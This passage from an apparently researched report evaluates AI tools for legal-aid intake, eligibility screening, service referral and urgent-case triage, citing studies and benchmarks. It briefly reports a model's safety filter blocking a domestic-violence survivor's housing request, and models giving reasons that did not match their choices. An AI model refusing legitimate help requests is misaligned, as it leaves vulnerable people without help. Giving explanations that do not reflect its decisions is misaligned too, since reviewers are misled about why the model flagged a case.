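If the vote doesn't produce a confident result, each model in FETCH generates three questions, and another model merges them into a final three. The person answers on a form, mostly by ticking boxes. For "I am getting kicked out", the questions are meant to establish whether the problem is an eviction or some other civil matter.

The tool's early questions were not very good. In *On Wednesdays, We Ask Questions*, Steenhuis and Harvey (2026) asked seven Oregon State Bar employees to try the tool. The employees complained about abbreviations such as SSDI (Social Security Disability Insurance), duplicate questions, and questions the person had already answered.

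The researchers then revised the instructions to the models twice and used GPT-5-nano to grade the resulting questions. The share that passed rose from 84% after the first revision to 90% after the second. But when an attorney with intake experience compared the questions from the two revisions for 146 requests, she preferred the first version 79 times and the second 64 times. She said that most of the time she didn't like either. The difference could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that the second revision made the questions worse, but it suggests that the improvement the AI grader found made little difference to an expert. GPT-5-nano had also helped write the questions, which may have biased its grading.

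After the researchers started using a stronger model, GPT-5, to help write the questions, bar staff reported being very happy with them, although the researchers haven't yet measured the improvement. The change costs about $300 more a year, which exceeds what the cheap models had saved.

#### The hidden-fact test

Steenhuis and Harvey next tested whether the questions lead to better referrals. They wrote 200 scenarios with the help of a language model, and an attorney reviewed them. Each scenario has an opening message and a hidden fact that should change the category. In one, the person writes that they hurt their knee and may have torn something, which sounds like a personal injury case. The hidden fact is that they were injured while stocking shelves at their part-time job, which makes it a workers' compensation case.

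FETCH classified the opening message and wrote its questions. In 138 scenarios (69%), the hidden fact would have been a relevant answer to one of them, so the researchers added it and had FETCH classify the request again.

| Category from the opening message | Category after the hidden fact | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Changed to the expected one | 72 |
| Right | Unchanged, counted as "still correct" | 26 |
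| Right | Changed to a wrong one | 4 |
| Wrong | Changed to the expected one | 18 |
| Wrong | Still wrong | 18 |

The follow-up questions corrected 18 wrong classifications and made 4 right ones wrong, so asking them is better than not asking. But only 90 of the 138 cases (65%) ended up in the expected category. Steenhuis and Harvey also count 26 of the others as correct, which would raise the figure to 84%.

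Many of those 26 probably shouldn't count as correct. In 14 injury cases, the person revealed that they were a contractor or off the clock, and FETCH still classified the case as workers' compensation, which generally covers employees hurt at work. The paper lists these 14 among its notable failures. All of them had started in the right category, and only four cases in the whole test changed from right to wrong, so at least ten of the 14 must be among the 26 counted as still correct.

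FETCH is known to have reached the expected category in 90 of the 200 scenarios (45%). The researchers chose tricky scenarios, so it should do much better on ordinary requests. Still, asking a good question doesn't guarantee a good referral. In scenarios that depended on the difference between a criminal case and a restraining order, FETCH asked a relevant question 19 times out of 20 but reached the expected category only three times. A service that tests its tool should check both whether the tool asks relevant questions and whether it uses the answers.

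#### Questions that the opening message doesn't prompt

FETCH did worst at finding out about domestic violence. It asked a relevant question in only 2 of 20 scenarios, although it reached the right category in both of those. In one scenario, someone asks how to separate from their partner after a lot of disagreements, without mentioning that the partner has cut off their access to the bank account and won't let them have money.

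The likely reason is that the message is clear but lacks a fact, as with the pension question that LITRG put to GOV.UK Chat. A request about separation looks like an ordinary divorce case. Steenhuis and Harvey point out that experts recommend asking about domestic violence in every family law intake because people may not mention it. They suggest adding fixed questions for certain kinds of case.

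In housing, it would also make sense for the tool to ask everyone who is being made to leave their home who wants them to go, with choices such as a landlord, a partner, a relative or a shelter. The question takes a few seconds to answer and doesn't rely on a model noticing that something is missing or on the person describing abuse in their first message.

People who use a general-purpose chatbot instead may not get such questions. Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, tested 23 chatbot models on situations drawn from court cases. Four attorneys reviewed ten conversations each, and one of their main criticisms was that the chatbots failed to ask for essential facts. In immigration cases this led to muddled lists of options, some of which could have made the person more visible to officials seeking to deport them. The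 chatbots also sometimes asked for sensitive information they didn't need.

The chatbots suggested a lawyer or legal aid organisation in 81% of their replies. However, the rate fell between the first and second reply for 22 of the 23 models, typically by about 13 percentage points. Someone who keeps asking questions is therefore less likely to be referred, even though by then they may be asking the chatbot to draft a court document. Escher and colleagues also report that newer models refer people less often, but this trend was not statistically significant.

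### Checking eligibility

Suppose the questions have established that the person getting kicked out is a tenant in Missouri whose landlord has threatened eviction in a letter but hasn't gone to court. Whether legal aid will take the case depends on where the tenant lives. In Kansas City, a tenant at risk of eviction qualifies even before a court case begins. The Mid-Missouri programme has 12 grounds for accepting a housing case. Such rules can change from week to week as grants start and end, and they often appear only in internal staff guides.

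In *Getting in the Door*, Steenhuis and Westermann (2024) describe a screening tool they built with Missouri's four legal aid programmes. Tenants can find it on a website or hear about it in the phone line's on-hold message. Ordinary code checks formal requirements such as location. A language model then reads the tenant's description alongside the programme's rules, which staff can update as plain text. It either concludes that the tenant does or doesn't qualify, or asks a follow-up question, up to a limit of ten.

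Steenhuis and Westermann tested eight models on 16 scenarios under the rules of three programmes, which gave 48 cases per model. The best model, GPT-4-turbo, had an F1 score of 0.82. F1, which has a maximum of 1, combines how often the model is right when it gives a particular answer with how many of the cases that call for that answer it finds. Together, the eight models asked 83 unnecessary questions, wrongly accepted 49 cases and wrongly denied only 3. The researchers conclude that even the worst models could be seen as safe for screening because they err on the side of caution.

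That caution limits how much a tool can shorten the queue. Readers can work out from the published scores how each model handled the 25 cases that the programmes would refuse.

| Models | Ineligible cases recognised (of 25) | Wrong denials |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 19 | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16 | 2 |
| The other six | 7 to 11 each | 0 |

The six models that never wrongly denied anyone also missed more than half of the people whom the programmes couldn't help, who would then wait in the phone queue. This seems the right trade-off when the alternative is to turn away a tenant who could have kept their home, but a manager shouldn't expect such a tool to remove most ineligible callers. GPT-4-turbo balanced the two kinds of error better, perhaps partly because the researchers had refined the instructions on that model.

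A managing attorney at one of the programmes also reviewed 11 simulated conversations and judged the result correct in 73% of them, but in 63% the tool had missed follow-up questions that would have improved the intake. All these models are now old, and newer ones should make fewer mistakes in reading the rules, but they still can't apply a rule change that staff haven't yet entered.

#### Using code for fixed rules

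Public benefits often have more precise rules than legal aid, so code can make more of the decision. Toles, Balwani and colleagues (*Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making*, 2025) tested this on 82 benefits and other opportunities in New York City. The tool had to question a simulated household and decide which of these the household was eligible for.

GPT-4o did badly when it handled the whole conversation itself. Its F1 score was 35.7 out of 100 with step-by-step reasoning and 40.8 without it. The tested models would ask for a child's age without first checking whether the household had any children. They also sometimes stopped asking questions before they had all the facts, or repeated a question with slight changes.

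The researchers then had the model turn each benefit's rules into a short computer program before the conversation began. The program starts with no information about the household and stops at the first fact it needs, such as age. The language model asks about that fact and records the answer in a fixed format, then the program runs again. This repeats until the program reaches a decision. The program skips any question that an earlier answer has made irrelevant. This method raised the F1 score to 55.6, a large improvement but still far too low for a real service. One of the researchers did the same task by hand and got 89.7% of decisions right.

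A service with few benefits could have staff write and check the program instead. *PeerCoPilot* (2025) describes a similar assistant for behavioural health organisations. GPT-4 extracts facts such as age, monthly income and savings from the person's information, and fixed formulas then assess eligibility. This prevents hallucination in the calculation, but GPT-4 can still give the formulas a wrong number. If someone says they earn $450 and the model records weekly pay as monthly, the formula will give an incorrect result with no sign of the error. Letting people check the recorded facts before the calculation would catch many such errors.

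Benchmarks for eligibility can be faulty. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) examines two records in the ShARC benchmark that give a model identical information. In both, someone from Minnesota who plans to study nursing asks whether they qualify for a programme for Native American students, without having said whether they are Native American. The answer marked correct is a question about the person's status in one record and "No" in the other. The only sensible response is to ask, but a model that did so both times would lose a point.

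#### The San Bernardino prototype

The Legal Aid Society of San Bernardino, the California organisation whose intake bottleneck Stanford Law School studied, has more than 30 eligibility rules. Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Legal Aid Intake & Screening AI* (2025) describes a prototype chatbot that students built to help with the organisation's housing cases. The chatbot first asks the tenant fixed questions on topics such as income and household size. It then invites the tenant to describe the problem, asks follow-up questions and writes a summary for staff, who make the decision.

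The students tested the chatbot on 16 scenarios. Its results matched those of a law student or attorney about 90% of the time, and it never turned away an eligible client. In one scenario, the client's income was slightly too high but a disability might have qualified them for an exception, and the chatbot passed the case to staff. These results are encouraging, but 16 scenarios are too few to show that wrong refusals are rare. Even if all 16 clients had been eligible, a tool that wrongly refuses 17% of eligible people would have about a one in twenty chance of refusing none of them.

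The chatbot was less reliable at handling a tenant's second problem. When a tenant faced eviction and also had mould in the apartment, its summary focused on the eviction and didn't highlight the possible claim over the mould, which an intake worker would probably have flagged. Early versions also didn't ask about court papers and hearing dates, which are among the most important facts in an eviction.

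Mock interviews took 5 to 10 minutes, compared with about 15 for a typical phone intake. The testers were staff and volunteers, so real clients may well take longer. More importantly, clients can do the interview at any hour without an adviser. Staff said the summaries could also save them a few minutes of note-writing per case.

### Matching a service that is open to the person

A tenant who qualifies for legal aid still needs an office that serves their county, is open when they can call, and doesn't require a document they have lost. They may also need somewhere to stay. The HoosierHelp benchmark tests the last step, referring people to help they can use, with 3,971 services from Indiana's 211 directory.

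In each of 240 conversations, a language model plays a person who needs one or two kinds of help. The model being tested asks questions, searches the directory and recommends services. It can filter the search by type of service, location, opening times, method of contact, documents and eligibility, and only services that pass every filter appear. If the model adds a requirement the person never mentioned, the search can miss the right service.

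Li and colleagues tested seven models. The best, Qwen3.7-Max, recommended exactly the right service or services in 67.5% of conversations, and GPT-5.4 did so in 64.2%. The scores depended heavily on how the conversation went.

| Situation | Qwen3.7-Max | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| A service fits the person's first request | 82.5% | 72.5% |
| No service fits at first | 52.5% | 55.8% |
| The person answers clearly | 85.4% | 81.3% |
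| The person contradicts themselves | 41.7% | 18.8% |

When no service fits at first, the simulated person would accept an alternative, such as another town or time, but says so only if asked. The model should ask what the person can change, then search again with everything else the same. In one failed conversation, someone in a small Indiana community wanted tax help on Friday afternoon. After finding nothing, the model dropped the time requirement, then searched a whole county without asking whether the person could travel. It recommended an office the person might not have been able to reach.

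Contradictions are even harder for the models. The simulated person might say that Thursday morning works for them but also that they cannot do Thursday morning. The models usually picked one version and searched, although the simulated person would have given the correct fact if asked to clarify. Few real people contradict themselves so directly, but a person under stress may well give two dates for the same hearing.

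In a case similar to that of the person getting kicked out, someone in Brazil, Indiana, needed housing or shelter and told GPT-4.1-mini to hurry up. The model then limited its search to services open at noon on Monday and added a county, though the person had mentioned neither, and it recommended the wrong organisation. An adviser under pressure could make a similar mistake, but would be less likely to invent a time.

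Models sometimes recommended the right service by luck. The best score for getting every search requirement right was only 38.8%, well below the scores for finding the right service. A model can overlook that someone has no photo ID and still find a suitable food bank, if that food bank doesn't require ID. The same omission might send another person across town to a food bank that does require it and turns them away.

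A real service might do better than these scores, because the benchmark accepts only one answer for each need when several services might be suitable. It might also do worse. The researchers removed about 60% of the directory's original records, many of them because details such as the required documents were unclear, but a real tool has to deal with entries like "call for details". Stronger models have appeared since the test, and nobody seems to have published HoosierHelp scores for them. They should be better at keeping track of what a person has said, so the 67.5% is best treated as a result for models from earlier in 2026.

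Better models won't fix a poor directory. *PeerCoPilot* lists only about 1,300 services, but people who work with clients vetted them. A small, vetted list may be more useful than a complete one that nobody has checked. Even an accurate entry seldom shows whether a shelter has a free bed tonight. The tests of FETCH, the Missouri tool and HoosierHelp also stop at the referral. A service could phone 50 people one week after the tool referred them and ask whether they reached the organisation and whether it took them on. This would reveal problems at all four steps, including those that no benchmark covers.

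### When the tool would turn someone away

If a tool refers someone who isn't eligible, that person loses time and the service must handle an extra call. Wrongly turning away an eligible person is worse, since they may give up without appearing in any call log. The tool should therefore send anyone it finds ineligible to a staff member who can check the result.

A person may also recognize a legal problem in a request that seems unrelated to the law. Steenhuis and Harvey describe a woman who told a new attorney that a voodoo doll was harming her. After enough questions, the attorney learned that a housemate was threatening the woman with violence, and helped her get a restraining order. A tool that classified her first message as non-legal and ended the conversation would have missed the threat. FETCH can classify messages this way, but Steenhuis didn't test this function extensively.

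Other cases are hard because the person probably has no legal case. In one message that Oregon staff tried, someone wanted their mother's ex-husband out of the house, but the mother was letting him live with her. Staff doubted that the sender had any legal right to remove him, though the sender might still have needed help if, for example, the mother was afraid of him. Steenhuis and Harvey decided not to have the tool screen out such people automatically because of ethical concerns.

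A model's safety filter can also block requests for help. In the Missouri test, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro blocked a message from a survivor of domestic violence whose landlord wouldn't renew the lease because the police had come. Steenhuis saw no such refusals in the later FETCH test, so this may now be rare. A service should still test the tool with messages about violence before launch, and make sure a blocked message goes to staff instead of producing an error.

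Most existing tools give people a way to reach someone. The Missouri tool gives its conclusion as a probability, such as "you probably qualify", and shows the programme's phone number whatever the result. Paladin's *Triage, Referral, and Intake the AI Way*, a report on a conference session, describes a Mid-Missouri tool that also lets people correct the AI's interpretation of their problem. This is a simple safeguard against misclassification, though it helps only those who can recognise the right category. In Virginia, where callers can wait up to two hours, a pilot lets them describe their problem aloud to an AI system that can pass the case to a paralegal.

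Oregon's tool is now available to the public. According to the Oregon State Bar's *Lawyer Referral Service* page, it matches people with a lawyer in about three to four minutes, and people who would rather talk to someone can phone on weekdays. But a phone number is a weak safeguard if the line is closed or overloaded. Someone the tool turns away on Friday evening has to remember to call on Monday, and may then wait on hold. It would be safer for the tool to save the conversation so that staff can contact the person.

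This need not take much staff time. Suppose a tool judges 200 people ineligible each week. Checking each summary for three minutes would take an adviser 10 hours, while interviewing each person for 20 minutes would take about 67. The adviser should also be able to see the whole conversation, as staff can with the San Bernardino prototype. The summary could look complete even if the tool never asked who was making the person leave, and only the conversation would show the omission.

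## Spotting urgent cases and handing them to a person

The adviser who checks those 200 summaries also has to decide which to read first. Knowing each case's subject doesn't help much, because a tenant with a hearing tomorrow and a tenant with two months' notice both have a housing problem.

When a tool moves an urgent caller to the front of the queue, everyone they overtake waits longer. Sorting by subject doesn't have this effect, because correctly labelling one caller's problem as debt takes nothing from the others. Mistakes about urgency are also harder to undo. The housing team can transfer a debt client who reaches it by accident, but a tenant who missed a hearing may already have lost their home, and a call to someone at risk of suicide can come too late.

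Urgency also changes while people wait. If nobody calls the tenant with two months' notice, that case will be urgent in seven weeks. A service therefore has to re-sort its whole queue every day.

### Fixed rules and scored questionnaires

The simplest method is a fixed rule, such as flagging every case with a court hearing in the next seven days. Staff can check the rule and explain it to a client, and it gives the same result every time. But it works only on facts the service has collected. A rule about violence is useless if nobody asks about it, as FETCH mostly failed to do. Keyword rules are even cruder. A search for "kill" would flag "these bills are killing me" and miss "I can't go on like this".

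A scored questionnaire combines many facts into one score. The best-known example in this field is the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool), which US homelessness services used for years to help decide who should get scarce housing. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that over a thousand communities in North America have used it. The version for single adults in the paper's St. Louis data has 35 questions, including how long the person has been without stable housing, whether they have taken an ambulance to hospital, and whether they exchange sex for money. On this version, a score of 0 to 3 is low priority, 4 to 7 is medium and 8 or more is high.

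Staff with little training can use the questionnaire quickly, but it relies on people telling a stranger about drug use, debts and abuse. Someone who doesn't disclose these problems gets a lower score. Researchers have also criticised the questionnaire for racial bias and poor predictions, and it has fallen out of favour.

The score is also often not enough to choose between people. In the St. Louis records for 2021 to 2024, 231 of 561 young people scored high, but only 103 of the 561 received intensive housing help. Even if all of that help had gone to high scorers, most high scorers would have received none.

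Caseworkers' decisions didn't follow the scores closely either. Among single adults, a randomly chosen person who received intensive help would rank higher on the VI-SPDAT than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 69% of the time. The figure was 53% for families and 51% for young people, close to the 50% expected by chance. Placements also depend on whether a suitable home is free when the person needs it, so the mismatch doesn't show that the caseworkers or the scores were wrong.

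### Language models that rank cases

A language model can read a message as the person wrote it, without making them answer 35 questions. But someone still has to define which cases should get priority. Homelessness services in the US are supposed to put the most vulnerable people first, but another reasonable policy would be to prioritize those who would benefit most from help.

Pokharel and colleagues showed eight models ten pairs of households and asked which household in each pair should get longer-term housing and which should go to an emergency shelter. When the models saw only predictions of how likely each household was to become homeless again, seven of the eight consistently favoured the household at lower risk, the opposite of the official policy. A service that asks a model to "prioritise" without saying how may therefore end up with a policy it did not choose.

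Two small models, one from the Llama family and one from DeepSeek, also ranked real households from their questionnaire answers. Each model ran twice on the same data. The correlation between Llama's two rankings was 0.13 to 0.25, depending on the group, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. DeepSeek's ranged from 0.03 to 0.48. A family near the top of one list could be almost anywhere on the other. The rankings also had little or no relation to the VI-SPDAT scores.

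#### Testing a ranking for consistency

The same group then developed a way to test a model before relying on its ranking. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) had three small models compare cases two at a time and combined the results into a ranking. The cases were the St. Louis households and 500 emergency department patients.

They measured consistency within a run by counting circular triads. A circular triad occurs when the model puts household A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A, so that no order fits all three judgements. The coefficient of consistency is

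ζ = 1 − T / T_max,

where T is the number of circular triads and T_max is the largest number possible. A model that never contradicts itself scores 1. In a large group T_max is about a quarter of all possible sets of three, so the share of sets that are circular is roughly (1 − ζ) / 4.

They measured consistency between runs with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. The share in opposite orders is therefore (1 − τ) / 2. The results for the 698 families were as follows.

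| Model | ζ | Sets of three that are circular | τ | Pairs that swap between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.867 | 1 in 30 | 0.880 | 1 in 17 |
| DeepSeek | 0.815 | 1 in 22 | 0.885 | 1 in 17 |
| Qwen | 0.793 | 1 in 19 | 0.930 | 1 in 29 |

Qwen's judgements contradicted each other most within a run, but its ranking changed least from one run to the next. Both can happen because a model can produce the same contradictory judgements every time. Pokharel and colleagues found the same pattern in most of their data and recommend checking both measures. Some of the differences are tiny, though, and for the emergency patients all three models had a τ of about 0.90.

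The share of circular sets of three cases stayed roughly the same however many cases the researchers included. They chose the smaller groups at random from the larger one, and three random cases from a random subset are three random cases from the whole, so the expected share has to be the same. The result therefore isn't evidence, as they suggest, that the models' contradictions extend beyond close calls. It does mean that a service can compare 30 randomly chosen past cases with one another, which takes 435 comparisons, and get a fair estimate of how often the model would contradict itself on hundreds.

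The results differed most between the two studies, which both used the same Llama model on the same St. Louis households. In 2025 the model's rankings barely agreed from run to run, while in 2026 its τ was between 0.88 and 0.92, even though τ usually gives lower values than the earlier measure. For the second study, the researchers had revised the prompt to improve consistency. The revised prompt defined vulnerability as the likelihood of needing homelessness services again within two years and asked for a short reason with each decision. The researchers found that asking for a reason made the decisions more consistent than asking for the decision alone, though they don't say by how much. A service should therefore repeat the consistency test whenever it edits the prompt.

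The 2026 study didn't test whether the models put the right people first, and a consistent ranking can still be wrong. A model that ranked everyone by surname would score perfectly on both measures. The models also sometimes chose one case and then gave an explanation that favoured the other, so an adviser shouldn't assume that the reason next to a flag is what produced it. All three models were small enough for the researchers to run on their own computers, which they did to protect confidential records. Larger models may do better, but many services also need to keep records confidential.

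Most services don't need a full ranking. Ranking 698 families by comparing even 40% of all possible pairs takes about 97,000 comparisons, and new people arrive every day. Sorting messages into "today", "this week" and "in turn" takes one judgement per message.

Some advice charities already use AI to flag urgent cases. HelpFirst, whose tool looks for specific risks in clients' records, describes its work with Citizens Advice Scotland in Coram's *From Insight to Impact 2025* (2025). The company reports that advisers unanimously felt more confident about identifying urgent cases, but it gives no figures for missed urgent cases or false alarms, which a service would need.

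### Missed cases and false alarms

Sensitivity is the share of urgent cases that a tool flags, and specificity is the share of non-urgent cases that it doesn't flag. Accuracy combines the two, so it can be high even when sensitivity is low. If 3% of contacts are urgent, a tool that never flags anyone is 97% accurate but misses every urgent case.

Suppose a service receives 1,000 contacts, of which 30 are urgent, and its tool has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The tool flags 27 of the 30 urgent cases and misses 3. It also flags 10% of the other 970, which is 97 false alarms. Only 22% of the 124 flagged contacts are urgent, because urgent cases are rare to begin with. If only 5 of the 1,000 were urgent, about one flag in 23 would be right.

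The staff time taken up by the 97 false alarms depends on what happens after a message is flagged. If an adviser reads each flagged message for three minutes, the false alarms take just under five hours, compared with 50 hours to read all 1,000 messages. If each flag instead leads straight to a 20-minute call, they take 32 hours, which an overloaded service doesn't have. Advisers may also start to skim flagged messages if four out of five turn out not to be urgent.

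False alarms also delay replies to the three people the tool missed. If the service answers messages in order of arrival, an urgent case is on average about 500th in line. If it answers all 124 flagged cases first, the people the tool didn't flag move back to about 562nd on average, so a missed person typically waits longer than they would without the tool. If an adviser reads the flags first and returns the false alarms to their old places, only 27 people move ahead, and a missed person is about 514th on average.

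Many tools give each message a score and flag those above a threshold that the service chooses. A lower threshold catches more urgent cases but raises more false alarms. The figures below are invented and assume that each flagged message takes three minutes to read.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Urgent cases missed | False alarms | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 98% | 9 | 19 | 2 hours |
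| Medium | 90% | 90% | 3 | 97 | 6 hours |
| Low | 97% | 70% | 1 | 291 | 16 hours |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium finds six more urgent cases and raises 78 more false alarms, or 13 for each extra case found. Lowering it from medium to low finds two more cases and raises 194 more false alarms, or 97 for each. The second change is worthwhile only if missing an urgent case is at least 97 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio could be reasonable, since a false alarm takes three minutes to deal with and a person whose urgent case is missed can lose their home.

 

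In practice, staff time limits how low the threshold can be. A service with four hours a day for reading flags can check 80, so it can't use a threshold that produces 124 a day. It could set a lower threshold for messages where a miss would do the most harm, such as those that mention violence or a child, and a higher one for the rest.

### Cases that need professional judgement

A tool's error rates can also differ between simple and complicated cases. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, studied this with a Toronto child welfare agency that wanted to know why some families stayed involved with it for so long. Each family has a plan that lists activities, such as attending mediation, and caseworkers write a note after each contact.

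The researchers asked a small Llama model whether each note showed progress or work on an activity in the plan. They ran it on 6,031 notes from 100 families and compared its answers with those of a researcher who read every note and consulted two colleagues at the agency about unclear ones. This task differs from finding urgent cases, but the published error rates convert directly to sensitivity and specificity.

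| Length of the family's case | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 5–145 days | 86.5% | 73.5% |
| 146–232 days | 86.5% | 67.6% |
| 233–387 days | 85.4% | 53.0% |
| 388–840 days | 86.6% | 61.8% |

The model was about as good at finding relevant notes in long cases as in short ones, but it marked many more irrelevant notes as relevant in the long cases. In the worked example, a triage tool with a specificity of 53% would raise 456 false alarms instead of 97.

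Some errors had practical causes. The researchers had removed names for privacy, so the model couldn't identify which parent a note was about. It also missed a note about a mother in hospital because it didn't recognise the hospital's acronym or "Form 1", which in Ontario authorises holding someone for a psychiatric assessment. A tool for spotting urgent cases could miss the note for the same reason. A list of local abbreviations would probably fix this.

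Other cases were hard for people too. In one, the plan was for separated parents to work with a mediator, but they were in such conflict that the caseworker reluctantly mediated instead. A prompt can't settle whether this counts as progress on the plan when the agency itself hasn't agreed. Its staff explained that managers might not count it because mediation isn't the caseworker's job, while frontline workers might because such help builds trust with a family.

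In another case, a parent kept cancelling visits with a child. Parents often cancel for ordinary reasons, and the first few cancellations seemed harmless. It became clear that they were a warning sign only after there had been several. A tool that reads one message at a time can't detect such a pattern. A service could give the tool the whole case history, or add a simple rule that sends a case to an adviser after a third missed appointment.

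Moon and colleagues conclude that models can help caseworkers find relevant information but shouldn't replace their judgement. The model made more errors in long, complicated cases, which are also the ones caseworkers would most want help with.

### When a real person describes the problem

The Toronto model read notes by trained caseworkers, whereas a public tool has to rely on what a worried person thinks to mention. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial at Oxford that measured how much difference this makes. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios written by doctors and asked what the condition might be and what to do, such as seeing a GP or going to A&E. Some participants used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever else they liked, most often a search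 engine.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports the results.

| | Condition identified | Right action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 95% | 56% |
| People using the models | under 35% | about 44% |

People who used a model chose the right action no more often than the control group, and they were worse at identifying the condition. Participants often didn't know what information the model needed, and they shared details a little at a time. The models gave both good and bad suggestions, which people couldn't tell apart, and some people ignored a correct answer.

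Small differences in wording could change the advice people received. Two participants described the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, to GPT-4o, and both mentioned a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever" and received advice to get medical help immediately. The other called it a "terrible headache" and received advice to rest in a dark room for a possible migraine, which could be fatal to follow in a real case.

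The models date from late 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking questions. But the models already identified nearly every condition when they had the full scenario, so more medical knowledge alone would have helped little. A tool that flags messages for staff avoids part of the problem, since the person doesn't have to recognise good advice and act on it, but the tool still depends on what the person writes. If sensitivity fell from 90% to about 71%, the same proportional drop as in the score for the right action, the tool in the worked example would miss 9 urgent cases instead of 3. Nobody has measured whether this happens, but a score from neatly written test messages is probably too high.

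### What should trigger a hand-over

Finding an urgent case helps only if a person then deals with it. Bradford Council in northern England has an AI assistant, Annie, for adult social care (help for disabled and older people and their carers). Annie answers on the web and on WhatsApp from sources the council has approved, according to the Local Government Association's *Bradford Council*. Annie has had about 50 conversations a week since October 2025, while the council's social care phone line takes over 4,500 calls a month.

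Annie involves staff in two cases. If someone asks more than four questions, it treats their situation as complex and directs them to the council's phone line and email. A monitoring system also flags any conversation that suggests a safeguarding issue, meaning possible abuse or neglect.

The question limit is easy to understand and test, but it measures the length of a conversation, not its urgency. It sends someone with five simple questions to the phone queue and may miss someone in danger who writes only one message. The monitoring system is therefore the more important trigger. None of its flags has led to a safeguarding case so far, but some revealed people without food or electricity, and the council sent them food parcels. A system that flagged only narrowly defined abuse might have missed them.

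A service can combine fixed triggers with a model's judgement and give each a response time. The times below are suggestions that each service would need to adjust to its staffing.

| Trigger | In office hours | When the office is closed |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate danger | Show the emergency number at once; duty adviser makes contact within 5 minutes | Show the emergency number at once; alert the on-call worker |
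| No food, heating, medicine or place to sleep tonight | Adviser calls within 2 hours | On-call worker reads the message within an hour |
| Hearing, eviction or deadline within 7 days | Adviser calls the same day | Adviser calls first thing next working day, or on-call worker acts if that is too late |
| Person asks for a human, or the tool can't help | Offer a transfer or a booked call | Book a call |

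The tool should always transfer someone who asks for a human, even if it detects nothing urgent, because they may have a reason they don't want to type.

### What to pass on, and to whom

When Annie directs someone to the phone line, it gives them a PIN. Staff can use the PIN to open the earlier conversation, so the person doesn't have to start again. This is a good solution for complex cases, but it depends on the person making the call. In an urgent case, the service should call them.

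To follow up an urgent case, a service needs to know who the person is. Annie shows a banner telling people not to enter personal details, and its monitoring system removes any they do enter, such as dates of birth. There is good reason for this, because the contents of each chat go to the company that supplies the assistant and to OpenAI, according to Bradford Council's *Adult Services Privacy Notice*. But without those details, staff could be unable to reach someone who sends an alarming message, especially on the web, where there is no WhatsApp number. A service could ask for a name and phone number only after a message is flagged as urgent, on a separate form that goes straight to staff and not to the model.

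The form should also ask when it is safe to call and whether to leave a voicemail, because a violent partner might answer the phone. The adviser needs the person's exact words that triggered the flag, any deadline, the language the person speaks and what the tool has already told them. If the tool wrongly told a tenant they had a month to respond, the adviser needs to know that before calling. The adviser should also be able to open the full conversation with one click.

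Each flag should go to one named person on a rota, because in a shared inbox everyone can assume that a colleague has dealt with it. If that person doesn't confirm within the time limit that they have seen the flag, the system should alert a second person. The service should also record when someone actually reached the client, because an adviser can open a flag without acting on it.

### Nights and weekends

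About a fifth of Annie's use is outside contact-centre hours. Bradford Council's *Annie* page describes it as a 24-hour source of non-urgent advice, but people with urgent problems may still write to it because they don't realise the problem is urgent or because it is open. The Local Government Association doesn't explain in its account who reads the safeguarding flags at night or how quickly.

Bradford Council's *Report a safeguarding adults concern* page gives one number for its daytime safeguarding team and another for an emergency duty team that takes over outside office hours. The office closes at 4.30pm on Fridays and reopens at 8.30am on Mondays, so a case flagged at closing time on Friday would wait 64 hours if it were left for the daytime team.

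Such teams can be very small. Neighbouring Calderdale usually has only one emergency social worker on duty, and call-backs may be delayed, according to Calderdale Council's *Emergency support (social care)* page. A tool that sent this person many false alarms could delay help for someone in real danger. This is unlikely at Annie's current volume of about 10 out-of-hours conversations a week, since a specificity of 90% would mean about one false alarm a week. If a fifth of the contacts in the worked example also came out of hours, that service would send the duty worker about 25 flags for every 1,000 contacts, and would need someone else to read them first.

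If nobody will read a message before Monday, the tool has to make that clear. On a Friday evening, "I've passed this on to our team" would be true but dangerous, because the person might stop looking for help. A safer message would be: "Nobody here will read this until 8.30 on Monday. If you can't wait, call this number now."

### A phone number always in view

Emergency numbers should stay on screen throughout the conversation, as fixed text that doesn't depend on the model detecting danger. Bradford lists its safeguarding and out-of-hours numbers on a different web page from the one that introduces Annie, and someone in a crisis may not look for them. On WhatsApp, where a service can't pin a banner above the chat in the same way, the tool could put the numbers in its first message and repeat them at the end of each reply.

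The display should change with the time of day so that nobody calls a closed office. The number also has to lead to a person quickly. If these calls join the same queue as all the others, someone whose urgent case the tool missed could wait as long as the callers in Missouri did. A separate menu option for people who are in danger or face a deadline that day would let them skip the queue, though some callers without an urgent problem will choose it too.

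## Setting an accuracy requirement and testing against it

A tool that is 90% accurate, as GOV.UK Chat was in its latest published results, gives 10,000 inaccurate answers in every 100,000. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious the errors are, so "at least 90% accurate" is not much use as a requirement. For example, 50 of those 10,000 errors might be serious enough that someone could lose a home or a benefit. A rival tool might be 95% accurate, but 500 of its 5,000 errors might be that serious. The rival would have the better score but make ten times as many serious errors.

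### A limit for each grade of error

A service can grade errors by what happens to a person who acts on the answer, and set a separate limit for each grade. The limits below are suggestions for a tool that answers the public directly.

| Grade | Cost to the person | Example | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | A click or a few seconds | The link goes to a general page | 1 in 10 |
| Moderate | A phone call, a wasted trip or a short delay | The answer names the wrong form | 1 in 50 |
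| Serious | Money, a home or a legal right | The answer gives an appeal deadline that is too late | 1 in 1,000 |
| Dangerous | Life or safety | The answer tells someone who hints at suicide to call on Monday | None in any test |

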